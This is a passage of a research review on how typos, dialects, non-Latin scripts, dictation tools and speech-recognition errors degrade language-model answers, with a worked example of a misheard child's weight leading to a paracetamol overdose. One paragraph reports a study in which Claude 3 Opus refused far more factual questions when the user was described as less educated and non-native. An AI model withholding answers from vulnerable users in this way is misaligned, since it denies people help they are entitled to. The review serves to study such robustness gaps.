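A model can recover a misspelled word only if it has learned that word. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use parts of drug names, counted how often 653 names appeared in the training text of the open model OLMo 3 7B. About 19% appeared fewer than 100 times, and 37 never appeared. The study also examined how much models depend on affixes, the parts that related drugs share, such as "-pril" in lisinopril. In each of three models, this dependence did not correlate with how the tokenizer divided the name, so a better tokenizer alone would probably not remove it.

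If a rare drug's name is misspelled, a model may therefore mistake it for a more common drug with a similar name. Pharmacists already know this hazard from pairs such as hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The experiments on rebuilding used mostly common words, so we can infer little about this risk from their success rates.

### What typing errors cost in HIVE

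HIVE, the suite of typing and speech perturbations from Hu and colleagues, measures how such errors affect final answers. It contains 17 kinds of change (11 for speech and dictation, six for typing), plus two controls that reorder parts of the question or the answer options. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks (standard test sets), three on school maths and one each on programming, science and common misconceptions. They used 200 questions from each benchmark except programming, which had 164, and repeated each test with five random seeds, which gave about 550,000 scored answers.

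The typing changes imitate specific typing mistakes, with a randomly chosen wrong letter for comparison. The examples come from a maths problem about a boy who uses two pads of paper a week.

| Typing error | Example | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter | "pazer" for "paper" | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key | "paoer" for "paper" | 5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | "sehets" for "sheets" | 2.8% |
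| Extra neighbouring key | "pasd" for "pad" | 2.1% |
| Letter doubled | "papper" for "paper" | 1.4% |
| Missed space | "aweek" for "a week" | 0.9% |

The models answered only 61% of the clean questions correctly, so the average relative loss of 3.0% is about 1.8 percentage points. Changes that imitate speech reduced accuracy more. Hitting a neighbouring key reduced it by about half a point less than typing a random wrong letter. Hu and colleagues conjecture that this is because the keyboard layout keeps common letter pairs apart, so a neighbouring key less often produces a plausible wrong token.

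The researchers tested two models on three benchmarks, varying the share of misspelled words from 6% to 100%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then dropped steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on one maths test fell by 30 to 40 points.

Several errors in one word did more damage than the same number spread over several words. Three errors in each of 20% of words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, although the totals were similar, at 60 and 50 errors per 100 words. A reader can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter, but may not recognise it with three.

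The 12% threshold is reassuring for long questions but much less so for short ones. HIVE's questions average about 41 words, so 12% means about five misspelled words with plenty of clean text around them. "Can i take ibuprofin w lisinopril, bp been high" has nine words, so a single misspelling is already 11%. In a message this short, it matters more which word the person misspells.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared random typos with typos that a program chose to do the most damage. Random typos lowered Mistral-7B's average score by 2.6 points, while four chosen typos lowered it by 11.9. For the larger Vicuna-33B, the drops were 0.6 and 9.7, even though the program had chosen the typos for Mistral. The chosen typos were a deliberate attack, and many were extra spaces that a reader would hardly notice. But an ordinary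 person can misspell an important word by accident, and in a health question the most important word is often the name of the medicine, which is also often the hardest to spell.

### Do surviving tokens explain the damage?

Hu and colleagues argue that the damage depends mainly on how many of the question's original tokens survive. They ran each clean question and its noisy copy through the model's own tokenizer, then calculated what share of the clean tokens remain in the noisy copy and what share of the noisy copy's tokens are new.

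Across 18 kinds of change, the share of original tokens that survived correlated with the change in accuracy at r = 0.79 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The share of added tokens correlated only weakly, at −0.28. Token survival accounts for about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in average accuracy loss between kinds of change, but it doesn't predict which individual question will fail.

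The extremes fit the theory well. Compressing a spoken question into terse text kept 52% of the original tokens and lowered the score by 15.3 points, while replacing words with others that sound alike kept 99% and lowered it by 0.3 points. There are exceptions, though. Adding fillers such as "um" to a written question kept 95% of the tokens but still lowered the score by 2.6 points, and moving the question ahead of the facts kept 96% and lowered it by 1.8.

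The correlation could also have another cause. The compressing rewrite sometimes removes facts as well as tokens, and an automated judge found that only 73% of the rewritten questions kept their original meaning. The correlation doesn't depend on this extreme case, since excluding it raises the correlation to 0.82. But each kind of change alters several things at once, and a correlation between 18 averages can't show that losing tokens causes the harm.

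Typing errors fit the theory less well. When errors changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by only 2.4. Hu and colleagues note that swaps and doublings leave every original letter in place. But a word can keep all its letters in order and still lose its original token, as "young" does when it is misspelled "youneg". For typing errors, the damage may depend more on whether the remaining letters still identify the word than on whether its token survives, which also fits the research on how models rebuild words.

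### What step-by-step reasoning can repair

Many newer models can "think", meaning that they write out working before they answer. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with 164 school maths questions, once with thinking on and once with it off. They report losses from each mode's own clean score. Subtracting these losses gives the accuracy a user would see:

| Version of the question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
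|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Random wrong letters | 71.4% | about 88% |
| Neighbouring keys | 71.9% | 86.6% |
| Added fillers | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Conversational speech | 72.3% | 82.9% |
| Compressed speech | 51.7% | 54.9% |

Thinking removed the measured loss from random wrong letters and most of the loss from neighbouring keys. The loss from conversational phrasing fell only from 6.4 points to 5.5. The loss from compressed speech grew from 27.0 points to 33.5, but only because the score on clean questions rose more than the score on noisy ones. A user would still get slightly more correct answers with thinking on, with every type of noise.

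Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that thinking helps when the change leaves the original tokens in place and fails when it destroys them, but their own results contradict this. Replacing a letter destroys the word's token and was the most harmful typing error in the suite, yet thinking completely repaired the damage.

A more likely explanation is that thinking helps when the rest of the question still shows what the person meant. In a problem about pads and sheets, "pazer" almost certainly means "paper". A model that writes "paper" in the first line of its working can then continue from the correct word. If a rewrite has dropped a condition, the model can't recover it from the question. Conversational phrasing usually keeps the facts but makes it less clear how they fit together, and careful working from a misread problem still gives a wrong answer. Researchers could test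 this explanation by checking whether the corrected word appears in the model's working, and whether removing it brings the error back.

The numbers are too small to settle the matter. A loss of 7.3 points on 164 questions is only about 12 questions. In Hu and colleagues' control, 7.5% of answers flipped between identical runs, so we would expect about 12 outcomes to change anyway, though in both directions. They recommend relying on the order of the results, not the exact values.

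### Typos in larger and newer models

HIVE's figures are for small models, and Hu and colleagues warn against using them as estimates for a leading commercial assistant. Larger models are usually more robust. In the word-guessing task, one typo in the most important word made the smallest Gemma 2 model fail on 14% of definitions and the largest on 5%. But in the multilingual typo study, the smallest and largest Gemma models lost nearly the same number of points.

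Leading models were already fairly resistant to typos a few years ago. Gan and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on questions with typos that their program had chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. With eight typos per question, GPT-4's score fell from 88% to 81% on school maths and from 86% to 82% on general knowledge. The older GPT-3.5's score on the same maths questions fell from 72% to 58%. Each test used only 100 questions. Random typos would probably have lowered GPT-4's scores less, but typos chosen to mislead GPT-4 itself might have lowered them more.

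More recent models show small losses as well, such as the drop of about 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*.

These gains probably don't come from tokenizers that handle misspellings better. Willison (2026) reports that a test text produced the same number of tokens for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family. This suggests that they share a tokenizer, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. If they do, GPT-6 receives "ibuprofin" in the same pieces as GPT-5.5, and any improvement comes from how it processes those pieces.

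A leading model in 2026 will therefore nearly always recover the meaning of a common word with an ordinary typo, especially if it reasons before answering. HIVE gives less evidence about the errors most likely to hurt someone, such as a wrong dose or a slip that turns one drug's name into another's, because its typing changes don't alter numbers and produce only non-words such as "pazer".

Small models also matter more to users than their rankings suggest. A company may use a cheap, fast model to rewrite questions or run the safety filter, and keep its best model for writing the answer. In that case, HIVE's losses could be a better guide to those early steps than to the answer itself.

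## How the cost differs by language, dialect and model

HIVE's questions are all in English, but people also write to chatbots in Hindi, Korean and Yorùbá, and in varieties of English that rarely appear in test questions. How much a typing error worsens the answers they get depends on the language, how people enter it, and which model the product runs.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* makes the broadest comparison. Its program, MulTypo, generates typing errors in 12 languages and 10 scripts. It uses each language's keyboard layout, so the errors in a Russian sentence are ones a Russian typist could plausibly make.

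The program first picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. "Ibuprofen" has nine letters and "with" has four, so "ibuprofen" is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo. Next it picks a letter in the word, never the first and more often one near the end, where people tend to slip. It then replaces the letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, drops it, adds a letter after it, or swaps it with the next one. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, since these slips usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

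The researchers tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, and tested each size with and without training to follow instructions. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering exam questions, solving school maths problems, and translating.

Typos affected sentence judgement the least. With typos in 10% of words, Qwen's score on that task hardly changed, while its score on passage questions fell from just over 50 to about 45. With typos in 70% of words, its maths score fell from about 40 to 27. A model can often judge two sentences from a few key words, but it usually needs every condition to solve a maths problem. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust, and adding worked examples to the prompt didn't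 narrow the gap between clean and noisy questions either.

The next table shows the points each model family lost with typos in 10% of words, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gained 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| German | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| French | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Greek | gained 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Arabic | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
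| Hindi | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Bengali | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Russian | 6.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The paper concludes that models are consistently most robust in English, or close to it, and tend to lose more points in languages with other scripts. Gemma's results fit this well, but Qwen's fit poorly, because Qwen lost fewer points in five of the other seven languages than in English. Hindi is the only language in which all three model families lost more points than in English. The Russian result also doesn't fit easily with the theory that more training text brings more robustness, because Gemma lost nearly 7 points in Russian even though there is plenty of Russian text to train on.

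Some of these differences come from the tests. The Greek average includes no maths, where heavy noise lowered scores most, and the Bengali average leaves out the sentence-judging task, where typos lowered scores least. OLMo lost only 1.2 points in Bengali, but its clean score was 20.3, so its score had little room to fall.

A second experiment avoids comparing different tasks by giving Qwen the same 60 competition maths problems in five languages. Under heavy noise, accuracy typically fell more in Bengali and Russian than in English, German and French. Sixty problems is a small sample, but the result is consistent with most of the table. It is also consistent with the translation results, where typos in the source text harmed translations into English more than translations from English.

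### Why writing systems fail differently

A wrong letter in an English word usually leaves the other letters visible and in place. That is not true of every writing system.

#### Korean

Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into square syllable blocks. The word for a cold, 감기 (*gamgi*), has two blocks, and the first contains the letters for *g*, *a* and *m*. If the typist misses the *m*, the result is 가기 (*gagi*), which means "going" and is a valid word, so a spelling checker doesn't flag it. If the typist hits the keys in the wrong order, the block splits into separate letters, which are rare in ordinary text, so few of the original tokens remain.

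Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put five kinds of error into 35,030 Korean exam questions and tested four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, the largest drop in score was 10.0 points. Deleting a quarter of the spaces between words barely lowered scores. Damaged syllables also lowered scores more than missing spaces did in two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

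Lee and Lee also checked their categories against about 730,000 real Korean input errors. Among the keyboard errors, 43.5% involved spacing, which did almost no harm, and only 3.9% involved letters in the wrong order, which did the most. An average over the five kinds of error therefore overstates the harm to a typical Korean typist.

The researchers then tried several remedies. When the error was a wrong letter, running the question through a Korean grammar corrector before giving it to the model made results worse for all four models. In one badly garbled question about accounting information, the corrector returned a fluent sentence without the word "accounting". Warning the model that the question might contain typos helped little, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's score on every kind of error.

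Asking the models to reason step by step helped with every kind of error but made their replies much longer. Lee and Lee propose Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought, which uses reasoning only when it seems necessary. After the model has processed a question, a simple classifier examines the model's internal numbers and estimates how likely the question is to contain a typo. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the model reasons before answering; otherwise it answers at once. Given one misspelled and one clean question, the classifier scored the misspelled one higher about 90 to 94% of the time, even for a kind of error left out of its training.

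On questions with letters in the wrong order, the Korean model A.X-Light had an accuracy of 46.2% without reasoning, 51.0% with the selective method and 52.1% with reasoning on every question. Qwen3-4B gained only about one percentage point from either method. Across the four models, replies were about 37% shorter with the selective method than with reasoning on every question.

Most of that gain probably didn't come from repairing typos, because reasoning also raised A.X-Light's score on clean questions, from 49.5% to 57.1%. The gap between clean and scrambled questions grew from 3.3 points to 5.0, and it grew for two of the other three models as well. As a control, Lee and Lee sent the same number of questions to reasoning but chose them at random, using only questions that all four models had answered correctly when clean. The classifier's choices beat the random ones by up to 2.3 points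 at the highest error rate and by almost nothing at the lowest. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a commercial model through an online service can't use it.

#### Japanese

Japanese typists commonly enter the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation". Mistyping it as "sanak" gives 三亜k, which is nonsense and shares no character with the intended word. The typist can also type "sanka" correctly but accept the wrong suggestion, such as 酸化, "oxidation", which is pronounced the same way.

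Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% when two keys were swapped and 54.2% when one key was wrong. Replacing a word with another that sounds the same lowered it only to 60.5%. In one question, this kind of error changed "currently" to "original sin", and the model still identified the right Nintendo controller.

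I would not read that last figure as proof that same-sound errors are safe. The substitutions came from a fixed list of words, so a question containing none of those words could hardly change. The answer options also contained no errors. When an error in a free-form health question produces a real word with another meaning, as when dictation turns "hypertension" into "hypotension", the model has no sign that anything went wrong.

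#### French

French writers often leave out accents and apostrophes in everyday messages, typing "ecole" for "école" or "jai" for "j'ai". Some omissions produce a different word, as when "divisé" ("divided") becomes "divise" ("divides").

In the French test set from Yu and colleagues, missing accents lowered scores less than keyboard slips did. With about 10% of words altered, Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points to missing accents and 4.0 to keyboard slips. Across the six models, keyboard slips lowered scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. French web text probably contains so many missing accents that models have learned to handle them. A rule-based correction step recovered between 0.2 and 0.9 points, averaged over all three kinds of noise.

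However, to keep each question's meaning intact, the study excluded words that differ only by an accent, such as "sûr" ("sure" or "safe") and "sur" ("on"). The small loss therefore applies only to accents that can be dropped without changing the meaning.

#### Yorùbá

Yorùbá uses marks above and below letters, and some of them show tone. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) gives the example of "Ògún" (a deity), "ogun" (war) and "ogún" (twenty). People often leave out the marks online, partly because the marks are hard to type on their keyboards. A reader then has to work out the word from the rest of the sentence.

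The experiment tested keyboard errors, so it doesn't show how missing tone marks affect performance. The researchers made 2,400 noisy versions of 50 questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini also graded the replies. With 10% of characters altered, the models scored 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5 for understanding the question. With 40% altered, they scored between 2.1 and 2.3. Scores fell much less when English translations of the same questions were altered in the same way.

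Altering 40% of the characters leaves text that few people would send. Altering 10% is still heavy but closer to real use, and these models coped with it well. At 30%, GPT-4o and Gemini understood the questions about equally badly, scoring 3.1 and 3.2, but GPT-4o declined to answer 13% of the time and Gemini 29%. When a model can't understand a question about medicines, declining or asking for clarification is better than answering.

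### Dialect and second-language writing

Many people write Yorùbá without tone marks, so leaving them out is not a mistake. Dialect spellings and grammar are not mistakes either, and the same is largely true of second-language writing. All these writers follow regular patterns that other people understand, and a product that "corrects" their sentences may remove meaning. For example, rewriting "bp been high" as "my blood pressure is high" removes the hint that the problem may be an old one.

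The most direct evidence on dialect comes from *One Language, Many Gaps* (2024), for which Lin, Mao and colleagues hired speakers of African American English to rewrite more than 1,200 test questions, including school maths and programming tasks. Nearly all the models tested, among them GPT, Claude and Llama models, did worse on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Both versions had the same correct answers, and the rewritten ones made sense to the people who wrote them, so it would be odd to blame the writing. The models are now old, and the size of the gap could be quite different in current ones.

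The effect of second-language writing is harder to isolate because the same person may also mistype. Liu and colleagues found that the combined loss in performance is hard to predict from separate tests.

What a model knows about the user can also affect its answers, even when the question is perfectly written. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. Noise in the questions did not cause this difference, but many chatbots now remember details about their users, and non-native phrasing can suggest the same things as a biography.

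### Which model the product runs

Two models of the same size can differ more in robustness than two languages do. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared how well 41 open models recognise what a user wants. An assistant needs this step to send a request to the right place. For example, "Set an alarm for 7am" should be labelled as a request to set an alarm. The noise test used 500 English requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible labels. Requests in this collection average about seven words, close to the length of many real chatbot questions.

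Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of clean requests right, random typos reduced accuracy by far the most. Swapping two neighbouring words reduced it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

| Model | Clean | With typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 60.1% | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.3 |

Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy but lost almost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 points, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning lost 25.9.

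Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B for input with many typos, but the table gives only weak support for this. With typos, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B are a point apart, or about five requests out of 500, and the researchers used only one random set of typos. If one request in ten contained typos, Qwen2-7B would get about 71% right overall and Qwen2.5-7B about 62%, so most users would be better off with Qwen2-7B even though it is less robust. However, someone who misspells every message gets noticeably worse service from Qwen2-7B than someone who types cleanly, while Qwen2.5-7B gives both nearly the same service.

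Converting the requests to lower case lowered scores by exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models, most likely because the requests were already in lower case. The test therefore can't show whether lower case affects a modern model, though it may well be harmless.

#### Does a larger model help?

In French, larger models lost less under the heavier noise. The loss fell from 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B to 0.7 for Qwen3-32B, and Gemma showed a similar pattern. In Korean, the larger of two related models lost more when letters were out of order, an average of 5.8 points against 3.5 for the smaller one. In the 12-language comparison, the small, medium and large Qwen models lost about 1.7, 4.0 and 2.9 points.

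Samsung's LANTERN, the letter-altering test from Kodavali and Singh, also covers small, medium and large open models, but the largest has about 13 billion parameters. So, like most of the other studies, it can't show how robust the leading commercial models are. Larger models answer more noisy questions correctly, mainly because they're more accurate on all questions. Whether noise lowers their accuracy less than it lowers smaller models' accuracy depends on the language and the model family.

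### Who carries most of the cost

People who write in languages with less training text, especially in non-Latin scripts, probably lose the most accuracy to typos. The models also do worse on their clean questions. Qwen averaged 38.3 on clean Bengali and 58.8 on English with typos. The two averages cover different tasks, so the 20-point gap is only a rough guide, but it is about three times the drop that typos cause in Bengali. A model that handles Bengali better would help a Bengali speaker more than careful typing would.

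Within any one language, the burden falls on people who misspell often, whose dialect is rare in the training text, or who use a product built on a cheap model that handles messy text poorly. These groups overlap, and someone writing in a second language on an old phone to a free chatbot may belong to all three.

I'm fairly confident that English speakers are better protected than speakers of Hindi, Bengali or Yorùbá, because separate studies with different models agree. The ranking of individual languages is much less certain. Russian came out worst in two model families but about average in the third, and all the typos were artificial. There is even less evidence on dialect, and most of it comes from models that companies have since replaced. The studies show which users get more wrong answers, but none measured harm to users.

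## Spoken questions, transcription errors and dictation tools

A person who types "ibuprofin" leaves a visible mistake that a model can recognise and repair. But when speech recognition fails, it usually writes a correctly spelled word that the person didn't say.

### Two designs of voice product

In many voice products, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text and a language model then answers the text. The recogniser estimates which speech sounds the recording contains and uses patterns from its training data to find the most probable sequence of words. The language model receives only that sequence, without the other likely wordings or the hesitation in the speaker's voice.

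The recogniser may also fill in unclear speech without marking the words as guesses. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found 69 stretches of speech they could not make out. The recogniser supplied words for 57 and skipped the other 12 without leaving a gap in the transcript.

In the second design, the model takes the audio directly. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example of each design failing in noise. The recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", which led the text model to choose the wrong object and action. The direct-audio model often recovered the general request, but in one case it replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar error in a health question could swap one medicine for another.

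Some direct-audio models also seem to make a transcript internally. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared the direct-audio model Ultravox with a system in which a separate speech recogniser passes its transcript to the same language model. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Billa could also read words of the transcript from Ultravox's internal layers. Such a model can make a transcription error without producing a transcript for the user to check.

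Audio also carries the speaker's voice, which can affect the model's advice. In *MedVoiceBias* (2025), GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery 26.5% of the time when given cases as text and 5.3% when given them as audio.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If someone says "I was at home" and the recogniser writes "I was not at home", the rate is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%. As Harrington and colleagues point out, "I was home" also scores 25%, although it means the same as the original.

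The best recognisers on a public leaderboard now average an error rate of about 4.4%, with roughly 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. Harrington and colleagues found errors in about 10% of the transcript of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester chatting in a quiet room. Most errors were substitutions that sounded like the original, and most substitutions changed the meaning, as when "music or radio" became "music already".

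Even a low word error rate affects many questions. If errors were independent, a 4.4% rate would put at least one error in about a third of ten-word questions, and a 10% rate would put at least one in about two-thirds. The true shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Many errors are also harmless.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the word error rate is a poor guide to which transcription errors matter. Two clinicians rated 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech, some from live calls to an automated phone service for people recovering from cataract surgery, and judged most of the errors harmless. But changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't" alters one word and reverses the meaning. The study deliberately included many bad transcriptions, so it can't be used to estimate how often callers are at risk.

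In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how background noise affects a system that writes medical notes. They added steady noise, such as traffic, to recordings of 272 acted consultations and ran the original and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model. The noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, which was 13.6% without it. One transcript changed the duration of a patient's pain from "two hours" to "two days". In another, a patient who had said "I don't see" a circular rash appeared to report one. Another language model judged which notes were unsafe, but these examples are plainly serious.

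### How a misheard number changes the advice

The bank NatWest recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) ran about 2,900 of these recordings through several speech recognisers and passed the transcripts to a language model that filled in a database request. The recognisers usually got numbers of days right, but they repeatedly transcribed "60" as "sixteen" or "six". When "60" became "sixteen", the assistant added up 16 days of spending and presented the total as the answer.

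A more garbled transcript can be safer. One speech recogniser turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The language model couldn't act on that and declined to answer, so the customer would know to try again.

The same kind of error could change a medicine dose, for example if a parent says, "My daughter weighs fifteen kilos, how much paracetamol can she have?" and the recogniser writes "fifty". The figures in the table are for a product that uses 15 mg per kilogram, a common upper limit for a single dose, and allows four doses a day.

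| | Correct transcript | Misheard transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the model receives | 15 kg | 50 kg |
| Single dose | 225 mg | 750 mg |
| Daily total | 900 mg | 3,000 mg |
| Daily total per kilogram of the child's real weight | 60 mg | 200 mg |

The last figure is an overdose that could damage the child's liver. The transcript looks normal because 50 kg is an ordinary weight for a teenager, and the model's arithmetic is correct. A stronger model would have no more evidence of the error, and neither would a safety filter that checks whether the dose suits the stated weight. The parent might notice the error from the label on a children's medicine or from a reply that began "For a child weighing 50 kg", but a reply that gave only the dose would offer no clue.

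### Speech styles and dictation tools in HIVE

HIVE, the suite that also supplied the typing results, tests how spoken phrasing affects answers even when every word is transcribed correctly. The researchers used a small language model to rewrite written questions in a spoken style, then processed the rewrites further, much as a dictation tool might. The last column below covers only questions that an automated judge rated as having kept their meaning.

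| What the model receives | Relative loss of accuracy | Loss where meaning was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Conversational speech | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Conversational speech, fillers deleted | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Conversational speech, tidied by Qwen | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Conversational speech, tidied by Llama | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Conversational speech, compressed | 24.1% | 14.9% |

The average loss is 9.7%, or 6.2 percentage points, about three times the average for typing errors. Without compression, the average loss falls to 6.8%.

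Hu and colleagues conclude that rewriting by dictation tools is the largest harm they measured. Their figures support this for compression but not for light tidying. The tidied questions started as conversational speech, which had already lost 7.4%, and tidying left that loss about the same. Tidying helped slightly when it preserved the meaning.

#### Why deleting "um" doesn't help

Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" to clean written questions lowered accuracy by a relative 4.4%, but deleting them from spoken questions did not improve it. Accuracy on the spoken questions was 4.6 points below the clean score with the fillers left in and 4.8 points below with them removed, a difference well within the variation between runs.

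Fillers alone can therefore cause harm, but other features of conversational speech cause as much harm without them. To find these features, Hu and colleagues read 20 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in written form but failed in conversational form. The model dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing in 11 cases, and lost track of the final question in five. In three more, the conversational rewrite had changed the problem's meaning. None of the failures was an arithmetic slip.

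In one of these problems, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the task is to find how many plays are left on two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. Given the written version, the model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. In the spoken version, the 1,000-play limit appeared in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both DVDs together, getting 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

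Missing punctuation can't explain much of this, because removing all capitals and punctuation from the written questions lowered performance by only 2.7%. The long, loosely joined sentences seem to hurt performance more, and deleting "um" doesn't fix them.

#### Why compression is the worst case

In the compressing step, a model was instructed to make each question as short and direct as possible while keeping every fact. This cut the average length from 41 words in the written original to about 26, but changed the meaning of about a quarter of the questions. These changes in meaning account for nearly two-fifths of the loss.

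The rest is harder to explain. Compression often moves the question to the front and packs several facts into one clause. For example, "two pads of paper every week, and each pad has thirty sheets" becomes "2 pads of 30 sheets per week". A careful reader can still work out the answer, but a small model has fewer cues for matching each number to what it describes. Compression lowered scores mostly in maths and programming, and by less than 3 points on the two multiple-choice tests.

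Some of the remaining loss may also come from changes in meaning that the judge missed. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model that did the compressing, and it could easily overlook its own mistakes. A commercial dictation tool with a stronger model would probably drop fewer facts, but the study didn't test one.

HIVE's speech tests, like its typing tests, used only small models, and none used recorded speech. Hu and colleagues chose not to run synthetic voices through a speech recogniser because a machine voice is so clear that the transcript would hardly differ from the original. Their results therefore don't cover misheard words, except in a mild test that replaced up to three words per question with similar-sounding ones.

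### How the two designs cope with background noise

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) had a synthetic voice read 1,500 questions and added increasing amounts of noise to the audio. The models answered each question from an error-free written passage. The table compares a speech recogniser that passes its transcript to Qwen2.5-7B with a model that takes audio directly and is built on the same language model.

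| Form of the question | Recogniser and text model | Direct-audio model |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 72.9% | not tested |
| Clear audio | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| Moderate noise | 70.5% | 75.1% |
| Noise ten times as powerful as the voice | 45.6% | 55.5% |

Moderate noise lowered the two-step design's score only slightly. With the heaviest noise, four text models of different strengths each kept about two-thirds of their original score. A better text model gave more correct answers overall but couldn't restore what the recogniser had lost. Adding a note that the transcript might contain errors didn't reliably help, and it lowered one model's score by 3.5 points.

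A single wrong character sometimes changed the question. In one case, the recogniser replaced "Qing dynasty" with "first dynasty". The test excluded questions containing digits, so it doesn't cover the kind of error in the paracetamol example.

The direct-audio model's lead grew from 3.8 points on clear audio to 9.9 in the heaviest noise, which supports Jung and Choi's suggestion that direct audio avoids some of the information lost in transcription. This can't explain the whole lead, because the direct-audio model scored higher on clear audio than the text model did on the original text. It was probably also better at the task for other reasons.

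Billa found the opposite in English. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, the best two-step system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the two-step system by 2 points at judging sentiment in clear audio but trailed it by 5.6 in this noise. The two studies used different languages, noises and direct-audio models, so neither design is safer in general. A developer has to test the product in the noise its users are likely to encounter.

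### Hesitations and self-corrections

In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) added hesitations and interruptions to 2,300 spoken questions and tested 22 models that take audio directly. On average, the models kept 89% of their normal accuracy with fillers and 90% with pauses. Repeating whole words did little harm, but repeating sounds within words, which is common in stuttering, reduced accuracy to 65% of normal.

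When the speaker began with irrelevant talk and then started over, most models either did well or failed almost completely. Across all the conditions, GPT-4o working from transcripts by Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, kept 95% of its accuracy on average, compared with 82% for the direct-audio models.

That pairing also kept 99% of its accuracy when the speaker asked one question and then replaced it with another. It did far worse in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of real people asking an assistant to carry out tasks such as booking a flight. When speakers corrected themselves midway, Whisper with GPT-4o completed 18% of the tasks, and the best direct-audio model, GPT-Realtime, completed 59%. The test includes only about 20 such recordings, and a task counted as a failure if any detail was wrong. Still, people correct details in health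 questions too, as in "she takes ten, no, twenty milligrams".

Speech recognition software can make spoken self-corrections harder to follow. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), transcription systems often output what the speaker seems to have intended rather than the exact words, and treat hesitations as errors to remove. If a speaker says "no" to correct a dose and the software deletes that word, the model receives two doses and no sign of which one is right.

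### Accents and impaired speech

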